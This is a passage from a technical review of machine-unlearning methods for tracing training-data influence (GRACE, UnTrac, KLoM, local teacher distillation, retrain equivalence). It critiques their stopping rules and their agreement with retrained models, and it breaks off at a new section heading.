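Their own results suggest that unlearning did go too far. The original Llama-2-7B solves 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. It solves none after unlearning problems about any one of five topics: backtracking (an algorithm that tries options and retreats from dead ends), divide and conquer, heaps, recursion or stacks. It is very hard to believe that a model trained without backtracking exercises would fail every HumanEval task, since most don't involve backtracking. The same five models still solve between 6% and 10% of the problems in MBPP, another set of Python tasks, where the original solves 17%. So they can still program to some extent, and the zeros may partly reflect damage to how they handle HumanEval's format.

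One of the 48 datasets is TeX, the language underlying LaTeX. Unlearning it lowered the score on ReCoRD, a reading comprehension test, from 32.7 to 0.8. The score also fell below 3 for eight other datasets, including books, Wikipedia, JavaScript and C, and to 6.7 for C4, a general crawl of the web. The test seems to be fragile under the procedure, and a control with random text would have shown how fragile. The drop for TeX is therefore weak evidence that TeX teaches a model to copy, although the answers in ReCoRD are names that occur in the passage.

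The forget sets also weren't all in the training data, which they must be to support a claim about origin. Meta has not released Llama-2's training data, and RedPajama only imitates that of the original LLaMA. For algorithms with too few examples, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 write more, and Llama-2 can't have trained on those. Unlearning those examples tests what happens when a model gets worse at a kind of problem, not what its training data contributed.

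### Shuffled text and other stopping rules

GRACE stops when the model's perplexity on the forget set reaches a target fixed in advance, which is the original model's perplexity on a shuffled copy of that set. Zhao and colleagues make the copy by cutting each document into pieces of between 1 and $n$ tokens, shuffling the pieces and joining them up again. They argue that shuffling destroys the knowledge and logic in a text but keeps its vocabulary, so a model whose perplexity on the real text reaches the target has completely forgotten that text.

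This may be a good test of whether a model has forgotten enough, but it is a poor estimate of what a model that never saw the corpus would do, because shuffling also destroys grammar. A model trained without mathematical Wikipedia would still have learned English grammar from the rest of its data, which would also include mathematics from scientific papers and question-and-answer sites. Its perplexity on mathematical articles would surely be above 5.60, but probably far closer to 5.60 than to 28.14. The target also depends on $n$, since longer pieces keep more of the original order and are easier to predict, and no value of $n$ corresponds to the absence of a corpus.

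According to Zhao and colleagues, earlier studies decided when to stop either by looking at examples of the model's output or by using unseen text similar to the forget set. For LaTeX, one could use papers written after the model's training data ends. The original model's loss on these papers measures how well it predicts LaTeX that it hasn't memorised. Zhao and colleagues reject this approach because nobody outside Meta knows what Llama-2 was trained on, though in many cases a document's date is enough to show that the model hasn't seen it.

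The more serious problem is that the target loss is too low for a question about a whole corpus. The original model has trained on a great deal of LaTeX and is good even at LaTeX it hasn't seen, so a model trained without any would have a higher loss. Stopping at this target would at best undo the memorisation of particular documents and leave the general skill in place.

The two rules probably err in opposite directions, because the retrained model's loss on the forget set should usually lie above the original model's loss on new text of the same kind and below its loss on shuffled text. A team could measure both values, record the induction scores at several points between them, and report the whole curve. If the induction heads vanish before the lower value or are still intact at the upper one, the result at least doesn't depend on the choice of stopping point. If they vanish somewhere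 in between, the result depends on the stopping rule, and the team has not learned much about LaTeX.

A model with the correct loss could still differ from one retrained without the data, because perplexity is an average. A model can reach the same perplexity on a LaTeX document by doing slightly worse on every token or by doing extremely badly on the backslashes alone. Gradient ascent could plausibly produce the second result, because making a few very common symbols unlikely is an easy way to raise the loss.

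### UnTrac, and why a single step has a justification

GRACE had no retrained models for comparison. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, by Masaru Isonuma and Ivan Titov, includes such a comparison, though on a much smaller model. Their method, UnTrac, measures influence by the change in test loss, as defined earlier, and unlearns by plain gradient ascent with no protection for other text.

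They also show how this relates to influence functions. Suppose that one batch contains the whole forget set $\mathcal{Z}$ and that unlearning takes a single step $\theta_1-\theta_0=A\sum_i\nabla L(z_i,\theta_0)$, where $A$ is a step size or a matrix that rescales the gradient. To first order, the change in loss on the test set $\mathcal{Z}'$ is

$$\mathcal{I}(\mathcal{Z}',\mathcal{Z})\approx\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\nabla L(z'_j,\theta_0)^{\top}A\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_0)$$

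If $A$ is just a number, this is the dot product of two gradients, a common measure of influence called GradDot. If $A$ is the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$, this is the standard influence function.

The version with the Hessian has a real claim to approximate retraining. The loss on the retain set equals the loss on all the data minus the loss on the forget set:

$$\sum_{z\in D_r}L(z,\theta)=\sum_{z\in D}L(z,\theta)-\sum_{z\in D_f}L(z,\theta)$$

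If the original weights minimise the first sum on the right, its gradient there is zero, and the gradient of the whole expression comes only from the forget set. One Newton step towards the retrained model is then approximately $+H^{-1}\sum_{z\in D_f}\nabla L(z,\theta_0)$, which is a step of gradient ascent corrected for curvature. This approximation holds when the forget set is small and the model is at a minimum of the loss. It doesn't justify a second step of ascent, because after the first step the retain loss has a gradient that opposes further ascent, and plain ascent ignores it.

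In their experiments, however, many unlearning steps worked better than one. They trained versions of OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on eight corpora that included news, books, Wikipedia and posts from the forum Hacker News. For each corpus, they also trained a model without it, keeping the number of training steps the same so that large corpora didn't seem influential merely because removing them shortened training. The table gives the correlations between the corpora's true influence and UnTrac's estimates on three test sets of harmful text: toxic statements (ToxiGen), gender-biased sentences (WinoBias) and false answers (TruthfulQA). UnTrac-Inv is a variant that needs less compute, and the last column gives the best of five older methods.

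| Test set | Corpus sizes | UnTrac | UnTrac-Inv | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | equal | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| WinoBias | equal | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| TruthfulQA | equal | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| ToxiGen | unequal | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| WinoBias | unequal | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | unequal | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

No older method does well throughout, so UnTrac is probably an improvement. But a correlation of 0.42 means that the estimates account for about 18% of the variation in the true influences, and one of 0.25 for about 6%. Isonuma and Titov also acknowledge that a correlation over only eight corpora can't be statistically significant here, and they average over subsets of each test set to make the results more reliable. Averaging reduces noise from the choice of test examples, but every subset still relies on the same eight retrained models.

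A claim about a feature's origin also needs stronger evidence than correlation. If UnTrac overstated the influence of every corpus tenfold, the correlations would be the same. That error wouldn't matter to someone deciding which corpus to filter first. But a team that wants to know whether induction heads would be missing or only a little weaker without a given corpus needs to know the size of the effect, so it must compare the unlearned and retrained models directly.

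UnTrac's results depended heavily on the optimiser. On ToxiGen, its correlation was 0.42 with Adam, which rescales the gradient for each weight by its recent size, but −0.15 with plain stochastic gradient steps and −0.24 with momentum added. Isonuma and Titov conclude that rescaling plays an important role, but step size may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference. They used the same learning rate for all optimisers, and at the same learning rate plain gradient steps usually move a language model's weights much less than Adam does. With very small steps, UnTrac is nearly the same as GradDot, which had a correlation of −0.12 on this test. Whatever the explanation, two procedures that both count as "gradient ascent on the forget set" ranked the corpora in almost unrelated ways, and researchers without retrained models could not tell which ranking to believe.

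They had an advantage here because they used the retrained models to choose the settings for ToxiGen. They kept those settings for the other tests, so the results on WinoBias and TruthfulQA are a fairer guide to how the method would do on a new problem.

Another experiment tested whether ascent removes a skill or only a style of answering. T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, was fine-tuned on four small datasets. One matched the test set in both task and answer format, one only in task, one only in format, and one in neither. Retraining without each dataset showed that the task mattered and the format mattered little. UnTrac also ranked the two datasets with the matching task highest, but it underrated the one that matched only in task and overrated the one that matched only in format. On a standardised scale, the true gap between these last two datasets was 1.76, and UnTrac's estimate was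 0.92. In a second set of tasks, the true gap was 1.86 and the estimate was 0.59.

Isonuma and Titov describe the effect of format as slight, but an error that removes half or more of a gap, in the same direction both times, seems substantial. The error also fits with how ascent works, since a model can quickly raise its loss on every example with a numerical answer by no longer answering in digits. With LaTeX, the model could similarly raise its loss by no longer producing backslashes and braces, which wouldn't show whether LaTeX taught it to copy.

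### Unlearning an output to find the data behind it

Running UnTrac on many datasets takes a lot of compute because each needs its own unlearned model. Unlearning one of the eight corpora took about four hours on a single GPU. UnTrac-Inv instead unlearns the test set once, then measures how much the loss rises on each training dataset. This works because the first-order formula above gives the same value when $\mathcal{Z}$ and $\mathcal{Z}'$ are swapped. The datasets whose loss rises most are presumably the ones that supported the test behaviour.

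The swap is exact only for a single step on one large batch. UnTrac-Inv's correlation rose over the first several passes through the test set, then gradually fell as its results diverged from UnTrac's. It also performed poorly throughout when the batch contained only one example. UnTrac-Inv therefore needs a stopping rule too, and Isonuma and Titov chose five steps by comparing with retrained models.

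One could adapt this to a feature by fine-tuning a model to lower its induction score and then checking which training documents it predicts worse. This would produce a list of documents that may have contributed to the induction heads, similar to the list Chen and colleagues obtained with influence functions. It would not produce a model without LaTeX, and testing the listed documents would still require retraining without them.

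Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, did carry out that last step for image generators. Their question was which training images had the most influence on a given generated image. They studied diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in stages. To unlearn a generated image $\hat z$, they began with an objective of the same form as gradient difference:

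$$L(\theta)=-L(\hat z,\theta)+\sum_{z\in D}L(z,\theta)$$

Computing the sum over all training images at every step would take too long, so they replaced it with a penalty on moving the weights, $\tfrac{N}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^{\top}F(\theta-\theta_0)$. Here $N$ is the number of training images and $F$ is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which is the average squared gradient for each weight. The penalty is large for weights to which the training loss is sensitive. It leads to the update

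$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla L(\hat z,\theta)$$

For models trained on MSCOCO, a collection of about 118,000 captioned photographs, one unlearning step was enough. The step changed only the weights that connect the caption to the image. Each training image was then scored by how much its loss had risen.

For each of 110 generated images, Wang and colleagues removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training images that their method scored highest, then trained a new model from scratch on the rest. They did the same for the images picked by competing methods. All the experiments on MSCOCO together took about 77,000 GPU-hours. Removing the top 500 images raised the loss on the generated image by 0.0056, and removing the top 4,000 raised it by 0.0098. Removing random images raised it by 0.0035 regardless of their number, so an increase of that size seems to come from retraining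 itself. On this measure, the method matched or beat all its rivals, but its margin over the best of them, an influence function called D-TRAK, was small. When Wang and colleagues instead compared the pixels of the images that the retrained models generated from the same noise, D-TRAK was better at finding training images whose removal changed the result.

Without the Fisher penalty, the method failed. When Wang and colleagues used plain gradient ascent, for either one step or ten, removing the training images it selected had no more effect than removing random ones. UnTrac failed in a similar way with plain gradient steps. The remedies are also related, since Adam, like the Fisher penalty, divides by an estimate of each weight's typical squared gradient, though Adam takes the square root first.

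This retraining check is among the most thorough in the unlearning literature, but it tests only the list of images. Wang and colleagues did not compare the model that had unlearned a picture with the models retrained without that picture's sources, and they call directly evaluating unlearning in large generative models an open problem. An unlearned model can be useful for finding influential data even if it is very different from a retrained one.

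The most recent method of this type changes both the objective and the stopping rule. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, object that earlier methods take a fixed number of steps with no limit on the loss, which may be too much for one image and too little for another. They combine ascent on the generated image with continued training on the full training set:

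$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\in D}\big[L(z,\theta)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(L(\hat z,\theta),\,L_{\text{null}}\big)\big]$$

The constant $L_{\text{null}}$ is the average loss of a network with random initial weights, and the second expectation is over the noise added to the image. Once the loss on the generated image exceeds $L_{\text{null}}$, raising it further brings no benefit. They set $\lambda=0.2$ and stop when the capped loss reaches 95% of $L_{\text{null}}$. They keep the optimiser and settings from the original training but use a learning rate ten times lower. To score a training image, they divide the change in its loss by the sum of its losses before and after unlearning. They use the same random noise for both models so that chance differences in noise don't hide the effect. They report that the method beats existing ones by a large margin on three image datasets.

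The cap prevents the runaway losses of plain ascent and would be easy to compute for a language model. But it would be a bad estimate of a retrained model's perplexity on the removed corpus. An untrained language model gives every token roughly the same probability, so for Llama-2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the cap would be a perplexity of about 32,000. The shuffled text in GRACE gave a target perplexity of about 28, and even that is probably too high.

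The rule probably overshoots for images as well. Serrà and colleagues retrained a model from scratch after removing a random 40% of its training images. From the same starting noise, the retrained model produced pictures strikingly similar to the original model's. A retrained model can thus remain good at an image without much of its training data, whereas their unlearned model is almost as bad at it as an untrained network. They don't claim that the retrained and unlearned models are alike. They justify the method by earlier findings that how much unlearning an output affects a training image correlates with how much unlearning that image affects the output, and they note that this doesn't establish that the training image caused the output.

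## Comparing the unlearned model's outputs with a retrained model's

UnTrac's correlations with retraining show at best that it ranks corpora by influence in roughly the right order. Even an exact estimate of influence wouldn't show that an unlearned model matches a retrained one, because influence is an average over a test set, and errors on individual texts can cancel. Suppose retraining without a corpus raises the loss on one test text by 0.2 and leaves the loss on another unchanged, while unlearning the corpus leaves the first loss unchanged and raises the second by 0.2. Both procedures raise the average loss by 0.1, so the estimate of influence is exactly right, but the unlearned model's loss differs from the retrained model's on both texts. Finding such errors requires comparing the two models input by input.

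Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, do this with a retrain-equivalence distance. If $\text{Pred}(\theta,x)$ is the vector of predictions that a model with weights $\theta$ makes on input $x$, the distance over $m$ test inputs is

$$d(\theta_{\text{unl}},\theta_{\text{retr}})=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|\text{Pred}(\theta_{\text{unl}},x_i)-\text{Pred}(\theta_{\text{retr}},x_i)\big\|^2$$

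Retrain equivalence holds when $d\le\varepsilon$ for a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. Since the differences are squared before averaging, errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. But $d$ is still an average, so it can hide large differences on a few inputs. Two models that differ by 0.1 on each of 1,000 inputs have a distance of 0.01, and so do two models that agree on 990 inputs and differ by 1 on the other ten. If those ten are the only inputs that resemble LaTeX, the second case is much worse for a study of LaTeX. Reporting the distance separately for LaTeX, source code and ordinary prose would be safer.

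The definition also doesn't specify the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Two models retrained on the same data with different seeds make somewhat different predictions, so even a retrained model would fail the test if $\varepsilon$ were very small. Choosing a sensible value requires retraining several models and measuring how much their predictions differ.

### Comparing a hundred models with a hundred

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, deal with this by comparing distributions. They train 100 image classifiers without the forget set. They also train 100 on all the data and unlearn the forget set from each. For a given image, every model produces a margin, which measures how strongly it favours the correct class over the others. This gives 100 margins from retrained models and 100 from unlearned ones. They sort each group into a histogram with 20 bins and compute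 the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two histograms, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\text{KLoM}(x)=D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{retr}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{unl}}(x)\big)$$

KLoM stands for "KL divergence of margins". A score of 0 means the histograms are identical. The divergence would be infinite if the retrained models filled a bin that the unlearned models left empty, so Georgiev and colleagues give empty bins a probability of $10^{-5}$, which caps the score at about 12. They compute a score for every image in the forget set, the retain set and a validation set, and report the 95th percentile for each set. A method that fails badly on a tenth of the images in a set therefore gets a bad result for that set, even if it matches the retrained models on the rest.

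An earlier test, U-LiRA, compares the unlearned model with a retrained one less directly. It measures how well an adversary who sees only the unlearned model's output on an image can tell whether the image came from the forget set or was never in the training data. The model passes if the adversary is right only half the time. Georgiev and colleagues point out that a model that gives the same output for every image would also pass. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, they found that gradient ascent run at too high a learning rate could get a nearly perfect U-LiRA score while cutting validation accuracy by 20%. KLoM penalises this drop because the retrained models it uses for comparison are accurate.

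They tested several methods on nine forget sets from CIFAR-10 and three from Living-17, a subset of ImageNet. Some forget sets were random and others were groups of similar images, such as dogs facing the same way. The older methods often scored worse overall than the unchanged original model. They also measured each method's accuracy at the settings that gave the best match on the forget set. After gradient ascent on one group of 500 images, the model classified 10.9% of images correctly, about as many as by guessing, compared with 88.5% for the retrained models.

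Georgiev and colleagues attribute these failures to what they call the missing targets problem. The loss on a forget example should rise only to the level it would have in a retrained model, and that level is unknown and different for every example. For some examples, the loss shouldn't rise at all. In a blog post about the method, Georgiev, Park and colleagues give a sentence from *Harry Potter* in which a man makes telephone calls and shouts. A model that had never trained on the book might predict this sentence just as well from other novels. The loss on some retained examples should also rise, because similar examples that helped the model predict them are among those being forgotten.

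SCRUB, for example, pushes a model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's while keeping its predictions on the retain set close to the original's. As it ran, different images reached their targets at different times, and many then overshot. So even if a team knew the retrained model's average loss on LaTeX and stopped unlearning there, some documents would be unlearned too much and others too little.

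### What happens when the targets are known

To test whether the missing targets were the obstacle, Georgiev and colleagues supplied them through a procedure called oracle matching. They took a retrained model's outputs on the forget set and on a small sample of the retain set, then fine-tuned the original model to reproduce them. This used less than 5% of the compute of retraining and brought the model close to the retrained ones on all three sets of images. Retraining from scratch had to run for more than 60% of its usual length to match the forget set equally well. A sample of about 4% of the training data was enough for the match to extend to most of the retained images outside the sample.

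This is encouraging for unlearning in general because it means that, at least for these classifiers, some weights near the original ones give almost the same predictions as retraining, and ordinary fine-tuning can find them. The problem with gradient ascent must then be mainly its objective. But oracle matching needs a retrained model, and a team that had one would study it directly.

Georgiev and colleagues therefore replace the retrained model's outputs with predictions from a datamodel, a statistical model that predicts what a network would output if it had trained on a different subset of the data. Their datamodels are linear. Each training example $i$ has a coefficient $\beta_i(x)$ for its effect on the output for $x$, so one can estimate the retrained model's output by subtracting the coefficients of the forget set from the original model's output $f_x(\theta_{\text{orig}})$:

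$$h(x)=f_x(\theta_{\text{orig}})-\sum_{i\in D_f}\beta_i(x)$$

Datamodel matching then fine-tunes the original model towards $h(x)$. On KLoM it did nearly as well as oracle matching and much better than the older methods. Its largest errors were on a minority of retained images. Georgiev and colleagues suspect this is because fine-tuning partly reversed the original model's overfitting. The unlearned models were also between 0.9 and 1.5 percentage points more accurate than the retrained ones on all nine CIFAR-10 forget sets. Although higher accuracy is usually desirable, it is an error here because the unlearned model is meant to match the retrained one.

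The main drawback is the compute needed to estimate the coefficients. For CIFAR-10, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 models, each on a random half of the data, and fitted a regression to the results. They leave this out of their compute comparisons because the same coefficients can be used for any number of forget sets. They found that 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning, and that TRAK, an approximation related to influence functions, was less accurate but took about a thousandth of the compute and still beat the older methods. A team with one question about LaTeX would still be far better off retraining once than training 1,000 models. Georgiev and colleagues also say that language models would need further techniques, because the method has to estimate a separate output for every class, and a language model has tens of thousands of possible next tokens.

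Linear datamodels may also be poorly suited to substitution claims, because adding up separate effects cannot describe two redundant sources. Georgiev and colleagues found that relations between examples matter. When they used only each image's effect on the prediction for that same image, the method still worked for random forget sets but got worse for groups of similar images. A corpus resembles a group of similar images much more than it resembles a random sample.

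Both matching procedures train the model on outputs alone. They might make a model predict like a network without induction heads while leaving its induction heads in place. Models with matching outputs can also differ in how fast they relearn.

Later work has used KLoM to test other methods. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) again compares 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones, and presents its results for gradient ascent on 10 random examples under the heading "The Ascent Forgets Illusion". Results on any very small random forget set need careful reading, because removing 10 random images from tens of thousands hardly changes what a network learns about other images. A method that does almost nothing will therefore score very well on the retain and validation sets. Reporting the original model's score before unlearning, as Georgiev and colleagues do, guards against mistaking such a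 score for successful unlearning.

*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that a different optimiser often halved the KLoM divergence on the retain set but did not improve it on the forget set. It computes KLoM with 10 bins and only 10 models, which give a very rough histogram. The score also depends on the number of bins and the probability assigned to empty ones, so the same value in two papers may mean different things.

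### Errors near the forget set

Percentiles show that a method fails on some inputs but not which ones. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, found that the failures cluster around the forget set. They trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-100, deleted half of the training images of couches, retrained, and compared the retrained models with several kinds of unlearned model. The table gives accuracies averaged over five runs. Influence unlearning adjusts the weights with an influence function, and the last column is their own method.

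| Images | Retrained | Gradient ascent | Influence unlearning | Local teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All retained training images | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| All test images | 72.1% | 69.6% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| Deleted couches | 47.4% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 53.4% |
| Retained couches | 99.7% | 66.6% | 74.6% | 97.4% |
| Test couches | 49.6% | 31.0% | 32.0% | 43.0% |

Influence unlearning looks almost as good as retraining in the first two rows, but the rows for couches show large errors in both directions. The retrained models recognise 47% of the deleted couches, about as many as of the test couches, because they learned what couches look like from the remaining images. After gradient ascent, the model recognises too many of the deleted couches and far too few of the others. Its accuracy is nearly the same on deleted and retained couches, at 68.6% and 66.6%, whereas retraining leaves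 a gap of more than 50 points. Gradient ascent seems to have made the model worse at couches in general, largely regardless of which images were in the forget set.

Dolgova and Stich also sorted the images by how similar their internal representations were to the average representation of the deleted couches. The gap between unlearned and retrained models grew with similarity on both training and test images. They found the same pattern when they deleted 90% of the couches, when they used five other classes, and when they used a different architecture on photographs of house numbers.

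A simple case shows why. Suppose that a linear regression predicts $x^{\top}\theta$, and that gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ removes one example $(x_f,y_f)$. Each step multiplies the error on that example by $g=1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2$. It also moves the weights along $x_f$, so the prediction for another example $x_q$ changes in proportion to the overlap $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$. Dolgova and Stich prove that after $T$ steps the expected squared error on a retained example $x_q$ exceeds the retrained model's by approximately

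$$\sigma^2\,\frac{(g^T-1)^2}{\|x_f\|^4}\,\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the data. An example with no overlap is unharmed, and doubling the overlap quadruples the harm. The harm also grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Continuing to train on the retain set does not guarantee that an unlearned model will match a retrained one on new inputs. Dolgova and Stich analyse a method that gives the forget examples random labels while training on the true labels of all the retained ones. In their simplified setting, the unlearned model ends up agreeing with the retrained model on every retained example, but it can still disagree on new inputs that share directions with the forget set. Good agreement on the retain set is therefore weak evidence of retrain equivalence, and a language model needs testing on unseen text, especially text that resembles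 the forget set.

If the forget set is LaTeX, its nearest neighbours would probably include other markup and source code, which are also full of repeated names. Gradient ascent might therefore unintentionally harm the model's performance most on the kinds of text where copying is most useful.

Their remedy, local teacher distillation, estimates the missing targets with little compute. They select the 1,000 retained images most similar to the deleted couches and train a small 8-layer network, the teacher, only on those images. The teacher never trains on the deleted couches, so its predictions on them are a guess at what a retrained model would predict. They then fine-tune the original model on the retain set with the true labels and on the deleted couches with the teacher's predictions as targets.

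The teacher classified 47.9% of the deleted couches correctly, close to the retrained models' 47.4%. The choice of neighbours was essential. A teacher trained on 1,000 random retained images classified only 0.3% correctly, presumably because few of those images were couches. The resulting unlearned model recognised 20.0% of the deleted couches. The procedure took about 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining.

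Dolgova and Stich set the parameters without using the retrained model, so the comparison with it is a fair test. The unlearned model's score on test images of couches was still almost 7 points below the retrained model's. The method also relies on the deleted images being alike, and for a more varied forget set Dolgova and Stich suggest using several teachers or clusters of neighbours. LaTeX documents would be such a set, since they range from physics papers to homework. A small network trained on their nearest neighbours may also be unable to form induction heads, in which case its predictions would be a poor guide to whether a large model would have formed them without the LaTeX documents.

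### Why the order of training matters

Yu and colleagues argue that some unlearning methods can't reliably achieve retrain equivalence, however well they are tuned. Their argument concerns local methods, such as gradient ascent and NPO, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. Two models trained on the same datasets in different orders will have different weights, but a local method has no information about the order. To achieve retrain equivalence, it would have to bring both models to the same predictions, but gradient ascent tends to make their predictions diverge.

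They prove this for linear regression in stages. Each stage fits a dataset $(X,y)$ while penalising movement away from the weights $\theta_{\text{prev}}$ that the previous stage produced:

$$\|X\theta-y\|^2+\mu\|\theta-\theta_{\text{prev}}\|^2$$

Two models start from zero. One trains on dataset $A$ and then $B$, and the other on $B$ and then $A$. Let $\Delta\theta_0=\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}$ be the difference between their weights after this training. Gradient ascent then runs on both models with the same step size $\eta$ and the same $k$ forget examples, whose inputs are the rows of $X_U$.

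The theorem says that the models' predictions on a test set move apart exponentially. For any number of steps $t$ beyond some constant $t_0$,

$$d\big(\theta_{AB}^{(t)},\theta_{BA}^{(t)}\big)\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma_U^2\,\|P_U\Delta\theta_0\|^2}{4m}\,(1+\rho_\star)^{2t}$$

Here $P_U$ projects onto the directions spanned by the forget examples, so $P_U\Delta\theta_0$ is the part of the initial difference in those directions. The number $\sigma_U$ measures how strongly the $m$ test inputs respond to changes in those directions, and $\rho_\star$ is an average growth rate that depends on the step size and the forget examples. All three quantities are positive with probability 1 if the data come from continuous distributions and there are at least as many test inputs as forget examples.

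The proof begins by writing out one step of ascent for each model and subtracting. The labels $y_U$ are the same for both models, so they cancel, leaving

$$\Delta\theta_t=(I+M_U)^t\,\Delta\theta_0,\qquad M_U=\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}X_U$$

The matrix $M_U$ is zero in every direction orthogonal to the forget examples, so the difference stays constant in those directions. In the directions the forget examples span, every eigenvalue of $M_U$ is positive, so the difference grows with each step. By Jensen's inequality, the average growth over these directions is at least $(1+\rho_\star)^t$. The constant part could offset some of this growth at first, but after step $t_0$ it can cancel at most half.

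The violation of retrain equivalence follows from the triangle inequality. If both models were within $\varepsilon$ of the same retrained model, they would be within $(\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\sqrt{\varepsilon})^2=4\varepsilon$ of each other. So if the lower bound on the difference between them exceeds $4\varepsilon$, at least one must be more than $\varepsilon$ from the retrained model.

Suppose a forget example has unit norm and label 1, and the step size is 0.05. Each ascent step multiplies the error on this example by $1+2\times0.05=1.1$. If one model starts with a prediction of 1.05 and the other with 0.95, the gap between them is 0.1. Ascent moves the first prediction up and the second down, away from the label. After 10 steps the gap is 0.26. After 50 steps it is $0.1\times1.1^{50}\approx11.7$, with one model predicting about 6.9 and the other about −4.9. A retrained model would make a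 single prediction, probably near 1, and neither model is now close to it.

In the example, the order of training creates only the initial gap. A gap of 0.1 from any other source would grow in the same way, and even a single model moves away from any fixed target at the same rate, as in Dolgova and Stich's formula. The theorem is therefore partly about the instability of gradient ascent, and stopping early limits the damage.

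Each order of training has its own retrained model, so the two unlearned models needn't agree. This might matter over a few steps, but not over many, because the gap between the two retrained models is fixed while the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing.

### Four orders of the same four stages

The design of the experiments avoids that objection. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama base models, with 1, 8 and 13 billion parameters, and two Qwen base models, with 1.5 and 14 billion. The training had four stages: following instructions, answering questions about fictitious authors, solving school mathematics problems, and refusing unsafe requests. They put the refusal stage first, second, third or last and kept the other three in the same order. Without the refusal stage, all four training sequences would be the same, so a single retrained model could serve as the target for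 all of them.

They then unlearned the refusals for one pass through the data with gradient ascent, NPO or SimNPO, a version of NPO that doesn't refer to the original model's probabilities. The forget score is the fall in the average log probability of a standard refusal and 20 rephrasings of it. These are the scores for gradient ascent:

| Model | Refusals first | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
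| Llama 1B | 7.893 | 5.341 | 6.346 | 0.178 |
| Llama 8B | 14.851 | 7.203 | 8.217 | 2.920 |
| Llama 13B | 0.475 | 0.330 | 0.621 | 0.146 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 5.330 | 10.082 | 8.143 | 0.547 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.119 | 1.368 | 2.704 | −0.855 |

For Llama 1B, the same procedure on the same data reduced the typical probability of a refusal by a factor of about 2,700 when the refusals came first in training and about 1.2 when they came last. In every row, the model that had just learned the refusals forgot them least, which Yu and colleagues call the recency effect. For Qwen 14B, the refusals even became more likely on average. Yu and colleagues report one exception among the 15 combinations of model and method, but their results contain two, SimNPO on each of the Qwen models.

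The side effects also depended on the order. The change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, varied by over 20% between orders. With gradient ascent, the change ranged from 0.121 to 0.362 for Llama 13B and from −0.225 to 0.059 for Qwen 14B.

Some of this could be because some models unlearn more slowly. All the models had one pass of unlearning, and a team that stopped at a fixed loss would have run the slow ones for longer. But the results for Qwen 1.5B suggest that stopping at a fixed loss wouldn't remove the problem. With gradient ascent, the model that learned the refusals first and the one that learned them last lost almost the same amount on the questions about fictitious authors, with scores of −0.559 and −0.566 on a scale where 1 means no change. But the first had a forget score of 5.33 and the second had 0.55. Running the second for longer would probably have increased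 its forgetting but also done more damage.

Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations. The divergence also appeared between some Llama models that had started with nearly identical predictions, so the initial probability of a refusal doesn't fully explain it. It persisted at other learning rates, and they also found the recency effect in Qwen 1.5B with a different learning-rate schedule. Four random seeds for Qwen 1.5B gave similar results over the first few steps, but the spread then widened steadily.

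In a smaller experiment, training order also affected what the model forgot. The experiment used six copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama, each trained on the same 40 unsafe requests. Every request had a refusal and two differently worded compliant answers, and each copy learned these three responses in a different order. Unlearning one of the compliant wordings by gradient ascent made only that wording unlikely in four of the models. In the other two, which had learned that wording first, both compliant wordings became less likely than the refusal. This fits the recency effect, though six models are too few to establish a rule. The same method can therefore remove a phrase from one model and a more general tendency from another. If unlearning LaTeX weakened copying in one model and only suppressed backslashes in another, the difference might come from when each had trained on LaTeX.

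It is unclear how much of this applies to pretraining. Pythia's training data is shuffled, so LaTeX appears throughout training rather than in one stage. Order would probably affect models pretrained on such a mixture less than it affected these fine-tuned ones. The problem would be more serious for a model whose developer had saved scientific papers for the final stage.

The result also applies only to methods that use forget-set gradients alone, such as UnTrac. GRACE, gradient difference and local teacher distillation also train on retained data, which could make models with different training histories more similar again. Yu and colleagues make no claim about methods that use retained data, certified unlearning, or changes to the original training that make later unlearning easier. They note that the amount of retained data needed tends to grow with the variety of the training distribution,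 which is a practical obstacle for a large language model.

Their experiments compare unlearned models only with one another, not with a model trained without the refusal stage, so the results don't show which order came closest to retraining, or whether any came close. The comparison still gives a lower bound on the error, by the same inequality as before. If two unlearned models are a distance $d$ apart and should both match one retrained model, at least one of them is at least $d/4$ away from it. A team that can't retrain could use this as a partial check, by unlearning LaTeX from original models trained with different seeds and measuring the distance between the results. A large distance would show that at least some of the unlearned models were wrong, provided that models retrained with those seeds would have agreed closely. A small distance would prove much less, since all the models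 could have the same error.

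## Testing by relearning whether information was removed

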